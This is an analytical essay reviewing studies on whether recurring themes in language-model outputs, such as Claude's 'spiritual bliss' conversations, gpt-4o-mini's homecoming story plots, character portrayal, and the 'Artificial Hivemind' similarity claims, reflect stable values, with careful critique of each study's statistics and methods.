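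The author then compared dense models, which use the whole network on every token, with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of it. Libraries appeared in 16.3% of the wishes from dense models and 27% of those from mixture-of-experts models, so the odds were about 1.9 times as high for mixture-of-experts models. The author likened these models to libraries and concluded that they think about themselves differently from dense models.

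The data do not support that conclusion. There were about 30 agents per model, and agents running on the same model are near-copies, so the 1,610 answers carry much less information about architecture than 1,610 independent answers would. When the author compared the averages of whole models, the *p*-value was 0.025, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 40. That would be respectable evidence for a hypothesis chosen in advance, but the author seems to have noticed the libraries while reading answers to a warm-up question for another study. With many possible themes and many ways to group 54 models, it is easy to find a one-in-40 result by chance.

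Even if the difference is real, the models' age or training data could explain it. Mixture-of-experts models tend to be newer than dense ones and to come from different companies, with different training data. The author allowed for model size and checked that the result held without DeepSeek's models, which helps but doesn't rule out these explanations. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a model can perceive its own architecture or express it in metaphors.

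The author also attached meaning to words such as "books" and "story", which appeared in over 60% of the library wishes, and suggested that the library helps models to organise their thought. But a wish about a library would contain the word "books" anyway. Endless libraries are also a familiar image in fiction, as in Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", and a model that has to invent an enjoyable prompt will probably write something like a story idea. There is no baseline for how often people answer the same question with a library, and without one we can't say that AI models are especially fond of libraries.

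### Conversations between copies of Claude

The best-known case of a theme that nobody requested comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a technical report released with the model in May 2025. Researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other, with instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved to spiritual and poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space that stood for silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state because the conversations kept ending up there.

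The company counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but it was absent from five out of six conversations and appeared 2,725 times in one.

People sometimes overstate the finding. The online post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts the share of conversations that reach the bliss state at about 100%. Anthropic reported that 90–100% of conversations included talk about consciousness, but wrote only that "most" reached the spiritual ending.

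The instruction to act freely cannot fully explain the bliss state. Anthropic also ran automated safety tests in which Claude had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of those conversations reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one, Claude began with plans for a criminal network and ended with short lines about a gateless gate.

Bowman and Fish, two Anthropic researchers, discussed the cause in the interview *Claude Finds God* (2025). Bowman favoured the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation that post-training gives Claude a slight tendency to be warm and open-hearted, which compounds when two copies talk because each picks up the other's warmth and adds a little. A tendency too small to notice in one reply could therefore dominate a long conversation. If every message were 5% warmer than the last, warmth would grow more than elevenfold over 50 messages.

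This explains why the conversations become extreme, but only partly explains the direction they take. One interviewer pointed out that a feedback loop should make them more and more manic, yet they eventually calm down and become nearly silent. Fish agreed that the shifts between phases were puzzling, and was surprised that this one tendency so consistently dominated Claude's others.

Each message builds on the ones before it, so the 30 turns of a conversation, like the ten tracks of the album, are closer to one observation than to many. The finding is solid because it rests on 200 separate conversations.

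*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) shows that the style a model ends up with depends partly on its partner. Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both debaters were copies of one model, their messages drifted toward a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. Repeated runs ended similarly, as did runs without assigned sides. The paper's score for how far apart the models end up is less convincing. It treats any value above 1 as a sign of separation, but the formula gives 2 for two models with statistically identical endings, and four of the eight models scored below 2. When two different models debated, each moved toward the other's style, but unequally. Claude Haiku mostly kept its own style and drew others toward it, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily toward its partner's.

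### What happened in later models

In April 2026, Anthropic reported the same kind of test on a series of models in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It again ran 200 conversations of 30 turns per model, with variations on the prompt "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's, and the way the conversations ended also changed.

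| Model | Most common topic | How conversations often ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange was a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to stop (55%) |

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found the bliss state in Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic says the state disappeared entirely from the 4.5 generation onward. The researchers ran five 60-message conversations with each of seven models. Sonnet 4.5 settled into the state within the first half of the conversation, as did Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

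The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic looked for long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had an LLM judge sort the conversations into six phases, and counted both "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression" as bliss. A conversation that shrank to single emoji might count under their definition but not under Anthropic's. The instructions also differed, and five conversations per model is a small sample.

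Any claim that Claude likes to talk about spirituality should specify which version of Claude it describes. Some other language models share this theme, but not all do. Anthropic found that each model had its own favourite topics and set of emoji, but left open whether these amount to personalities or are habits of style that come from training.

### From a favourite topic to a value

A topic that a model keeps returning to might show what it prefers, meaning what it would choose over something else. The post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* considers preference as an explanation for Claude's bliss state, along with the dynamics of conversation and the limits of the model. One commenter thought the preference explanation was nearly proved, because Claude had described the transcripts as joyous when Anthropic showed them to it. A reply objected that calling a state joyous is different from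 steering toward it. Claude would probably call many other conversations joyous too, and its choices between tasks didn't seem to show a strong preference for bliss.

Those choices come from another experiment in the 2025 system card. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks, let it carry out whichever it preferred, and rated the tasks by how often Claude chose them, much as chess players are rated by their wins. Anthropic found no consistent preference for any topic or type of task. A guide to building a cheap water filter was among the highest-rated tasks, and the question in the reply is why two copies of Claude that are free to do anything don't write one.

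The objection is good but not decisive, because the topics were broad, such as science and the humanities, and a narrower preference for questions about consciousness could have gone unnoticed. One of the other highly rated tasks was a short poem about a philosophical concept. But there is further evidence against a preference for bliss. When the copies could end their conversation at any time, they discussed consciousness and thanked each other, then stopped after about seven turns, before the spiritual part. If they had been steering toward bliss, we would expect them to continue until they reached it.

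The same experiment did find a strong preference against harmful tasks. Anthropic included tasks such as "Do nothing", and 87% of the harmful tasks rated below these, compared with 8% of those with a positive impact. Avoiding harm is much closer to a value than a fondness for any subject is, because it is an end and can guide choices in chemistry as well as in history. However, this evidence comes from choices between tasks, and a count of what Claude writes about would not have revealed the preference.

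Topic counts also leave out a text's stance, so a sermon and an attack on the church could both be labeled "religion". One of the DeepSeek texts that Kwon and Zou print sounds like a sermon and quotes John and Matthew, but the 4.6% covers all texts about religion, whatever their stance. A topic can be common without reflecting a conviction, as with Fortran, DeepSeek's most common programming topic. The plots and endings of stories offer more evidence of an outlook, because characters make choices and face the consequences.

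A favourite theme could still affect the values that a model expresses later in the same conversation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested this by adding survey questions and harmful requests to the end of finished conversations. After conversations that reached the bliss state, models were more likely to agree that truth is relative and that nature is conscious, and they gave safe replies to the harmful requests more often. But most of the bliss conversations came from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and most of the others from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok, so the difference may come from the models rather than the bliss state. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, harmful requests were also less likely to succeed after a conversation about arithmetic.

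## Do the stories that models write favour particular values?

Stories can show more than a favourite topic, because characters want things and the ending shows who gets them. If the heroes of a model's stories keep giving up one goal for another, the pattern is at least about goals rather than just topics. The best-known such pattern is a plot about saving a small town.

### One plot for 236 countries

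For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, or 11,800 in all. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential American story", with "Norwegian", "Angolan" and so on in place of "American". They later added 50 stories with no country named.

In most of the American stories, a woman returns to her small home town after stressful years in the city. An old friend or neighbour tells her that people are leaving, or that a developer wants to knock down the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town recovers, and she stays on as an artist, writer or organiser. The Norwegian stories add a forest spirit who warns the heroine that people and nature are out of balance, but she usually solves the problem the same way. In one story for Ghana, young people are absorbed in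 their phones until the hero holds a festival and teaches everyone traditional dances. Some Indian heroes leave the village for an education, but many of them come back.

Small details repeat too. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles that start with "The Last Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories are titled "The Whispering Pines". Applying the exact method used earlier for poems to the American count gives an underlying rate of "Last Train" titles between 32% and 61%, so such titles are a real habit of this model under this prompt.

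Rettberg and Wigers conclude that the stories favour stability over change and tradition over growth, and that they play down real conflicts. Words such as "attack", "gun" and "kill" are absent from the Palestinian stories. In one of them, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, and years of murals, vigils and poetry lead to a peace agreement that lets them go home. The Israeli stories are mostly about friendship between Jews and Arabs, and the opponents are vague figures, such as masked individuals or a developer who wants to build hotels on an olive grove. There are exceptions, such as a Palestinian story in which soldiers with batons advance on a group of young men and the conflict is not resolved.

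The journal Open Research Europe published the first version of the paper in July 2025, before peer review. The University of Bergen's *AI Stories* page, which describes the research project behind the paper, dates it to 2026.

### How the researchers found the plot

Rettberg identified the plot by reading the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampling stories from many other countries. After about ten stories from a country, the same content kept returning. Rettberg and Wigers also counted words, though a word count can't detect a plot. "Heart" came first, followed by "story", "feel", "spirit" and "village". They note that this resembles earlier findings that AI poems favour words such as "heart", "embrace", "echo" and "whisper".

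The paper gives no count of how many of the 11,800 stories follow the plot. The claim that they "overwhelmingly" do so is an expert reader's judgement based on a sample. It is probably right for the four countries whose stories Rettberg read closely, and less certain for the other 232.

The researchers also used a program to label the emotion in each story. It could process only 300 to 400 words, so they gave it 50-word summaries written by gpt-4o-mini. If the model tends to soften conflicts, it may have softened them again in the summaries. The program was also trained on tweets and had no label for neutral text, so its results add little to the reading.

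### What a single prompt can show

One small model and one prompt wording are a narrow base for a claim about AI stories, because a different wording could change the plots. In tests in 2023, the model often summarised existing novels unless the prompt contained the word "potential". When Rettberg and Wigers later left the word out, the model usually wrote in the language of each country instead of English.

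The nationality in the prompt is a bigger problem. Someone asked for "a Norwegian story" has to make it Norwegian, and fjords, folklore and grandmothers are an easy way to do that, so the heritage in these stories comes partly from the prompt. Rettberg and Wigers also generated 50 stories without naming a country, to find the model's default story. Those would help to settle this, but the paper does not describe them. The dataset is public, so anyone could check whether the protagonists of those stories also return home and hold a festival.

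The length may also have shaped the plot. A story of 1,500 words has room for about one problem and one solution, and a family feud over three generations would need more space. A festival is a convenient ending because it brings the whole cast together in one scene.

There is no set of human stories written in response to this prompt either. Rettberg and Wigers instead compare the American plot with Hallmark films, an American brand of sentimental television drama. They cite a New York Times analysis of 424 of these films, which found that in 40% the heroine returned to the small town where she grew up. They contrast the Norwegian plot with the folktales about Askeladden, who leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back. Rettberg and Wigers leave open whether the prompt caused the similarity.

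### Stability is one reading of the plot

Even if the plot is as common as they think, the stories may not favour stability. One way to test this reading is with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which researchers often apply to language models. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) summarises one of the theory's two main contrasts as openness to change versus conservation. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) lists definitions of Schwartz's ten values, including tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion), which belongs to conservation, and self-direction (independent thought and action), which belongs to openness to change.

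The heroine of the village plot respects her town's customs, but she also gives up her career, takes charge of other people and often becomes an artist. She does this for her neighbours, which Schwartz would count as benevolence. One coder could reasonably place the story near conservation and another near openness to change.

A political reading is just as uncertain. Nostalgia for small towns and distrust of the big city sound conservative, but the villain is often a property developer, the characters respond through community organising, and some of the Norwegian villages become models of ecological living, which all sound more left-wing. Rettberg and Wigers consider whether the plot resembles the fascist myth of national rebirth and conclude that it does not. The characters don't want to conquer anyone, and the stories never mention the nation. The theme of a community recovering its past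 is well supported for the countries whose stories they read closely, but seeing a preference for stability over change in that theme is a further interpretation.

### Human and machine versions of the same premise

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compare stories by newer and larger models with human ones. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash work out a writing prompt for each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.1 compared a sample of the human and machine stories and proposed features on which they differed. Gemini 3 Flash then labelled every story on 304 such features.

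| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| How openly the story states its moral, from 1 to 5 | 3.28 | 3.94 |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Characters debate philosophy | 34% | 59% |
| The protagonist's own choice settles the ending | 46% | 69% |
| The ending comes through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |

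The differences in the top half of the table are about how the stories are told. A story can state any moral openly, so the models' habit of explaining themes doesn't show which morals they favour. The differences in the bottom half are more closely related to values. In the models' stories, protagonists more often control how things turn out, more often come to terms with their situation, and are less often morally mixed.

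Russell and colleagues chose these features because they separate human stories from machine stories especially well. The table therefore shows where the two kinds of story differ most. They differ less on many of the other features.

Some of the moralising may also have come from the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had instructions to preserve each story's "thematic direction" in its summary, so the models received a hint about the theme before they began. The human authors had no summary. A writer who is given a theme will probably make it visible. The human stories had also passed through editors, who tend to cut a narrator's explanation of the moral. We don't know how the models would compare with ordinary people writing from the same prompts.

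### How far to trust the labels

Gemini 3 Flash wrote a fifth of the machine stories and also did all the labelling. Russell and colleagues had two people check 240 of its labels, from 12 stories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's average agreement with the two people was 0.84, higher than their agreement with each other (0.74).

A second check was much less favourable. In *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, Sedaghat Payam (2026) relabelled 14 of the features in 200 of the machine stories. The new labels matched the old ones in 85.5% of stories on whether the narrator uses "I" or "she", and in 77% on the shape of the plot. But they matched in only 34.5% on how fully the ending closes the story, and in 28.5% on whether the protagonist mostly takes the initiative or reacts.

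Sedaghat Payam worked alone and started from labels that an AI had suggested, so the new labels aren't clearly better than Gemini's. Sedaghat Payam often judged that a protagonist took most of the key actions where Gemini had labelled the initiative as mixed. If these judgements are right, the protagonists of these stories are even more active than Gemini's labels suggest. The check did not cover moralising.

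Random labelling errors would make human and machine stories look more alike, so they can't have produced the gaps in the table. Only errors that depend on who wrote the story could do that, for instance if Gemini labels the polished prose of other models as preachier than human prose with the same content. People could test this by labelling a few hundred stories without knowing who wrote them.

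Counting values is harder still, because the result can depend heavily on which model is the judge. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people and models read existing stories and stated the moral of each, and LLM judges marked which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. GPT-4o marked none of the ten values for 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the models' morals, while Gemini marked none for 4.8% and 0.1%.

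These morals are interpretations of other people's stories, but a study of generated fiction would have the same problem. A value is easier to code when the moral names it plainly. Models state their morals more openly than human authors do, so a coder would find more values in the models' stories even if both favoured the same values. A fair comparison would look at how common each value is relative to the others and ignore the total.

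### Differences between models

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that model stories were "homogeneously positive" and short on tension, while human stories were more suspenseful and varied. That fits the warm villages in gpt-4o-mini's stories, but it no longer describes every model. In StoryScope, 88% of Gemini 3 Flash's stories had bleak and oppressive settings. Some of the premises came from horror and other dark fiction, but all five models received the same premises, and Gemini's stories had the bleakest settings and the tidiest endings.

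Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated literary tradition with reverence in 62% of its stories, compared with 39% to 56% for the other authors, and its plots escalated the least. GPT-5.4 was more likely than the other models to leave a reconciliation partial or ambiguous. A claim that AI fiction as a whole favours harmony or tradition would have to hold for models that differ in these ways, but Rettberg and Wigers tested only one model.

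### Who acts in the stories

Other studies in 2026 looked at which kinds of people appear in generated stories and what they get to do. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a line in which an animal says, "I must go to the river" (or to a farm, kitchen or store). Using seven animals and several temperatures, they collected 23,800 stories and checked which pronouns the models used for the animal. Readers of the data journalism site *The Pudding* had earlier completed 1,327 stories from nearly the same line.

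| Reference to the animal | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| "He" | 40.6% | 39.9% |
| "She" | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| "It", "they" or only the animal's name | 57.2% | 46.7% |

People also made animals male more often than female, by about three to one, but the models did so by more than 18 to one. On average, models used "he" almost exactly as often as people did and used neutral wording where some people would have used "she". Individual models differed widely, though. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of the animals male, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 34.3% male. Claude wrote the most female animals, but in only 3.8% of its stories.

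Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral wording, which looks fair in any one story, can remove female characters almost entirely, so it makes sense to count characters across many stories. Such a skew isn't yet evidence of a value, because a model that calls a bear "he" need not favour men's interests over women's. It would still matter to the children who hear the stories.

Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, studied the roles of older characters. They had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 write 594 stories of about 500 words on everyday subjects such as online banking or making friends. A third were about "an older adult", a third about "a younger adult" and a third about "a person". Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the characters without being shown which model wrote each story or which age the prompt specified.

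When the prompt specified only "a person", the median protagonist was 30, and 6% were between 40 and 59. Older protagonists had a median age of 72. Someone younger helped them in about 55% of their stories, and someone their own age in 8%. Sometimes the helper made the decision for the older person. In one story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad".

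Older protagonists solved the central problem themselves in 46% of their stories, and younger ones in 57%. This gap was not statistically significant when Sojib and colleagues kept repeated stories together in their test. They did this because they had requested each story three times from each model, and repeated stories tend to be alike. Gemini, for example, named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur. If all 198 stories in each group had been independent, the gap would have been just large enough to be significant. The evidence that older characters solve their own problems less often is therefore much weaker than the evidence about who helps whom.

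The paper did not compare these stories with human writing, so they may be no more patronising than what people would write. Still, the examples show condescension that a count of positive and negative words would miss. The sentence quoted in the paper's title is cheerful, but "despite her age" implies that ambition in an older woman is surprising.

### Where recurring themes may come from

#### The training text

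The most obvious source is the text that models learn from. OpenAI has not published a full list of gpt-4o-mini's training data, but Rettberg and Wigers think it probably includes summaries of Hallmark films and self-published romances. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a randomised study of people writing stories with varying amounts of AI help, offers some indirect support for this kind of explanation. The more of the creative work the AI did, the more the stories relied on popular genres such as fantasy, crime and science fiction, and the less on personal experience. An LLM judge found an average of 3.45 genres per story when people wrote alone and 4.07 when the AI did the most. The researchers think the training text is the likely reason, but they did not test this.

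However, the training text can't easily explain why a plot is nearly universal. If 40% of the relevant stories in the training text had the homecoming plot and a model had simply learned the proportions, it would use the plot about 40% of the time at temperature 1. Rettberg and Wigers describe language models as "normalising", meaning that common patterns become more common and outliers disappear. Pretraining alone does not have this effect, so something else has to narrow the choice, such as a low temperature, a prompt that suits only one kind of story, or post-training.

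#### The taste of raters

Post-training can narrow it a great deal. A common method of training on rated pairs rewards the model for responses that raters would prefer and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. A number called *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that, between two otherwise similar stories, raters choose the one with a certain theme a fraction *q* of the time. If the training reaches its goal exactly, then

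$$\text{odds of the theme after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model initially ends 30% of its stories with a reconciliation, and raters prefer such endings 60% of the time. If *β* is 1, the share rises only to 39%. If *β* is 0.1, which researchers often use, it rises to 96%. Real training doesn't fully reach this ideal, but a mild, ordinary preference among raters could still turn a common ending into the usual one.

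That makes raters a plausible source of the warm endings, but neither Rettberg and Wigers nor Russell and colleagues measured what raters like in a story. Gemini's bleak settings also don't fit this explanation, unless Google's raters like bleakness or raters prefer warmth only in endings.

#### Caution about offence

Rettberg and Wigers suspect that developers' caution has removed conflict from the stories. Developers filter violent and hateful pages out of the training text, and later train models to refuse requests involving harassment, extremism and similar subjects. Many good novels contain all of these. As evidence, the paper cites refusal scores from an OpenAI document about its o-series of reasoning models. The suspicion may be right, but this document doesn't support it because gpt-4o-mini isn't in that series.

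The lack of romance is better evidence. Hallmark films are mostly love stories, and gpt-4o-mini's stories contain almost no romance. If the plot came straight from the films, the stories should include romance too. Rettberg and Wigers mention that one definition of toxic language, which researchers applied to a collection of self-published novels, includes flirtation. Filtering by such a definition could produce stories that resemble Hallmark films but lack the romance.

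But caution can't be the whole explanation. It should affect stories about wars and elections more than stories about a quarrel over an inheritance. The conflicts in gpt-4o-mini's stories are mild even when the setting is Norway, where a more dramatic plot would hardly offend anyone. This suggests that the model's stories are mild in general, as we would expect if raters preferred mild stories.

The pronouns in the animal stories are similarly puzzling. Finkley and colleagues suspect that post-training affects them, because two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, behaved differently, though they add that the training text may differ too. "He" was far more common in GPT-5.1's stories than in people's, but caution about gender should have reduced "he" as much as "she". Such caution could explain why models often write "it", though people also write "it" about animals.

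#### Deliberate character training

Companies also give their models a personality on purpose. Claude, for example, was once instructed to avoid hackneyed imagery, and the warmth behind its spiritual conversations may be deliberate too. Claude Sonnet 4.6's calm plots and respect for literary tradition would fit a developer's wish for a thoughtful, even-tempered model.

It is plausible that the stories models write favour particular values, but this is hard to show. GPT-5.4 used gossip to drive the plot in 64% of its stories, a higher share than any other author in StoryScope, and OpenAI is unlikely to have trained it to do this. If a model can develop a distinctive habit that nobody intended, Claude's distinctive habits are only weak evidence that anyone intended them.

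#### Comparing base and post-trained models

The best way to separate these sources would be to give a base model and its post-trained version the same story openings. A theme already common in the base model's stories must come from pretraining or the prompt. If the theme appears only after post-training, it more likely comes from raters, caution or character training.

All the models in the studies of generated stories described here had been through post-training. Comparing their stories with those of base models would be inexpensive, because the base versions of OLMo 3, which Finkley and colleagues used, and Llama 3.1, which Sojib and colleagues used, are freely available. The closest evidence so far on the effect of post-training comes from Kwon and Zou's study, in which models wrote more varied metaphors about time without the chat template, but those models had also been through post-training.

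*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, a survey by Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), lists the effect of pretraining on narrative among the questions for future research. *AI STORIES*, Rettberg's proposal for the Bergen project, describes a more direct test, in which the team would train models on particular kinds of narrative and then look for the same structures in what the models write.

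### Can a theme with an ordinary source be a value?

Suppose the village plot does come from Hallmark films and raters' tastes. A sceptic would say that the plot then isn't evidence of a value, because the model has learned how a certain kind of story goes. A screenwriter might write forty films about the joys of small towns and be happy living in Los Angeles. We wouldn't infer the screenwriter's values from the films, and we have even less reason to infer a model's values from its stories, since it wrote only what someone requested.

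The reply is that all values come from somewhere, and people learn theirs from parents, schools and stories. A woman who learned to value tradition from her grandmother still values it. The definition of a value orientation in the first section also doesn't include its source, so gpt-4o-mini would have a traditional orientation if it favoured tradition in every kind of task, even if it had learned to do so entirely from television.

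I think a tendency can count as a value even if its source is ordinary. But the sceptic is right that the source matters as evidence, because it affects how widely we should expect the tendency to appear. A habit that belongs to a genre should disappear outside that genre. If gpt-4o-mini writes stories in which heroines return to their village, but gives balanced advice to a real user who is thinking of leaving one, the plot is a storytelling habit. A preference that comes from raters could also appear in speeches, letters and advice, because raters judge those too. Deliberate character training is the most likely of these sources to produce a value orientation, because it is meant to make a model behave consistently across tasks.

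Caution is the hardest case. A company might train a model to avoid violent subjects only because it fears lawsuits and bad publicity. If the model then avoided violence in war stories but recommended aggressive tactics in a business dispute, it would have learned which subjects are sensitive. But if it steered fictional wars, family quarrels and business disputes toward negotiation, it would favour peaceful solutions in practice, whatever the company's motive.

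The stories' preference for tradition may not extend far beyond them. Rettberg and Wigers cite work by Tao and colleagues, who gave OpenAI models simple prompts and found that they defaulted to self-expression values, which are common in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. A reader who knew only the 11,800 stories would probably have expected a general attachment to tradition instead. But Tao and colleagues used different models and a different task, so their finding doesn't settle the matter for gpt-4o-mini.

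## How consistent are a model's creative choices from one run to the next?

A theme can reflect a model's values only if the model keeps returning to it, whether the theme comes from old films or from the taste of raters. The simplest test is to send a model the same request many times and see how much the replies vary. Researchers have done this with short texts such as metaphors, and with plans for stories. Their results seem to conflict, largely because they measured similarity in different ways and compared it with different things. In one study, even different models seem to write almost the same thing, while in another, two story plans by the same model may share only three of twenty ingredients.

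### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known claim that models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with GPT-4, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", and had each model answer every request 50 times at temperature 1. The 25 models in the main analysis produced 125,000 replies.

The researchers compared them with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Developers train such a model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If we picture each list as an arrow, the similarity of texts *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

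$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At 0.8, the threshold that matters most in this debate, they are about 37 degrees apart. Jiang and colleagues print some pairs that make the scale easier to understand.

| Pair of replies | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Two short essays on global warming, identical except for "its" and "climate change's" | 0.996 |
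| Two metaphors in which time is a river that carries moments away | 0.862 |
| Two river metaphors, one of them about a river without bridges | 0.689 |
| A river metaphor and a tapestry metaphor | 0.663 |

The last two scores are almost equal, although only one of the two pairs shares a central image. Embedding similarity depends on subject, vocabulary, length and tone as well as ideas.

Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity score over all pairs of the 50 replies each model gave to each request. For 25 of the larger or stronger models, the average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Across their full list of more than 70 models, the figure is about 70%, because small models repeat themselves less. The smallest Qwen 1.5 model averaged above 0.8 on 23 of the 100 requests, and the largest on 84. Small models may vary more partly because they wander off the subject, so a low score isn't always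 a sign of imagination.

Replies from different models also resembled each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Replies by a late 2024 version of GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.88 with one another, 0.81 with those of DeepSeek V3 and 0.75 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jiang and colleagues called the whole pattern an "Artificial Hivemind" and warned that people who rely on such models could write and think more alike.

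Jiang and colleagues asked people how many reasonable answers each of 100 sample requests allowed, and about a third of the ratings were "more than 20". Yet responses were only slightly less similar for the requests that at least one person had rated "more than 20" (0.80) than for the others (0.84).

### The comparison behind the threshold

A similarity of 0.8 has to be judged against a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared replies to the same request with replies to different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy. When they repeated it, replies to different requests had a median similarity of about 0.11. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same question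 would be more alike than that, whoever wrote them.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how similar two replies to the same request are when they express different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. They used replies from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had given them, and sorted the replies by idea in two ways. For 50 requests, a program grouped replies by their embeddings. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 read the replies and assigned each one a core idea. The median similarity between two replies with different ideas was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second.

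| Pairs of replies | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas according to Claude | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas according to the embeddings | 32% |
| Same request, whatever the ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | At least 61% |

A pair may therefore score above the 0.8 threshold even if one piece is about a river and the other is about a thief. But pairs in the original study pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and that difference still needs an explanation.

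We can use it to work out roughly how many pairs must share an idea. Let *f* be that share, and suppose that every pair with a shared idea scores above 0.8, along with 20% of the rest:

$$f + 0.20\,(1 - f) = 0.61 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 0.51$$

If 32% replaces 20%, *f* is about 0.43, so at least two pairs in five would share an idea. The true share must be higher, because some pairs with the same idea score below 0.8, as in the example of the river without bridges. This bound is rough because the percentages come from different sets of models and sampling settings. Still, it suggests that models do repeat ideas, but less often than similarity scores alone imply.

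Scores are also a weak guide to any particular pair. If we take one pair that shares an idea and one that doesn't, the first scores higher only about 73% of the time.

Another of the original measurements has no null at all. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 replies to each request, picked the 50 most similar to each other, and found that they came from about eight models on average. They took this as a sign of strong convergence. If the models shared nothing, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues worked out the opposite extreme, in which the models are indistinguishable and the 50 are in effect a random draw. The chance that a given model is missing from such a draw is about 0.125, so the expected number of models is

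$$25 \times (1 - 0.125) \approx 21.9$$

Eight is closer to 1 than to 22, so the models still seem to have habits of their own. But even varied writers would produce some close matches, and nobody has worked out how many writers to expect in that case.

### What the metaphors about time contain

In the paper's most striking example, Jiang and colleagues first wrote that the metaphors about time "form just two primary clusters", one about a river and one about a weaver. They based this on a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the same kind of plot from new replies, it captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the subject and the embedding model. Such a plot can easily make a collection of replies look simpler than it is.

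They then checked the claim without embeddings. They collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, most of them newer than those in the original study. Claude Fable 5 labelled what each reply compared time to, and did the same for the original study's 2,150 replies.

| Time is compared to | All 750 new replies | The 617 new replies with one metaphor | 2,150 original replies |
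|---|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

The river dominates, many other images each appear rarely, and there is no second cluster of weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues stress this variety because it means that models can already produce alternatives without retraining. However, most of the variety comes from five models that often answered with several metaphors. Of the 37 images in the new replies, 26 never appeared in a reply that chose a single metaphor. The middle column is therefore a better guide to what a model will choose, and the river's lead is greater there.

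The replies vary more in what they say about the river. Claude found 49 different points made with the image in the new replies, and an average reply made four points in all. In one of the original examples, which is close to advice, we cannot stop the river but can choose how to move within it. In another, closer to a lament, the river sweeps moments away before anyone can grasp them. A reader looking for a model's outlook would learn more from such differences, which a count of images would not show, than from the river itself.

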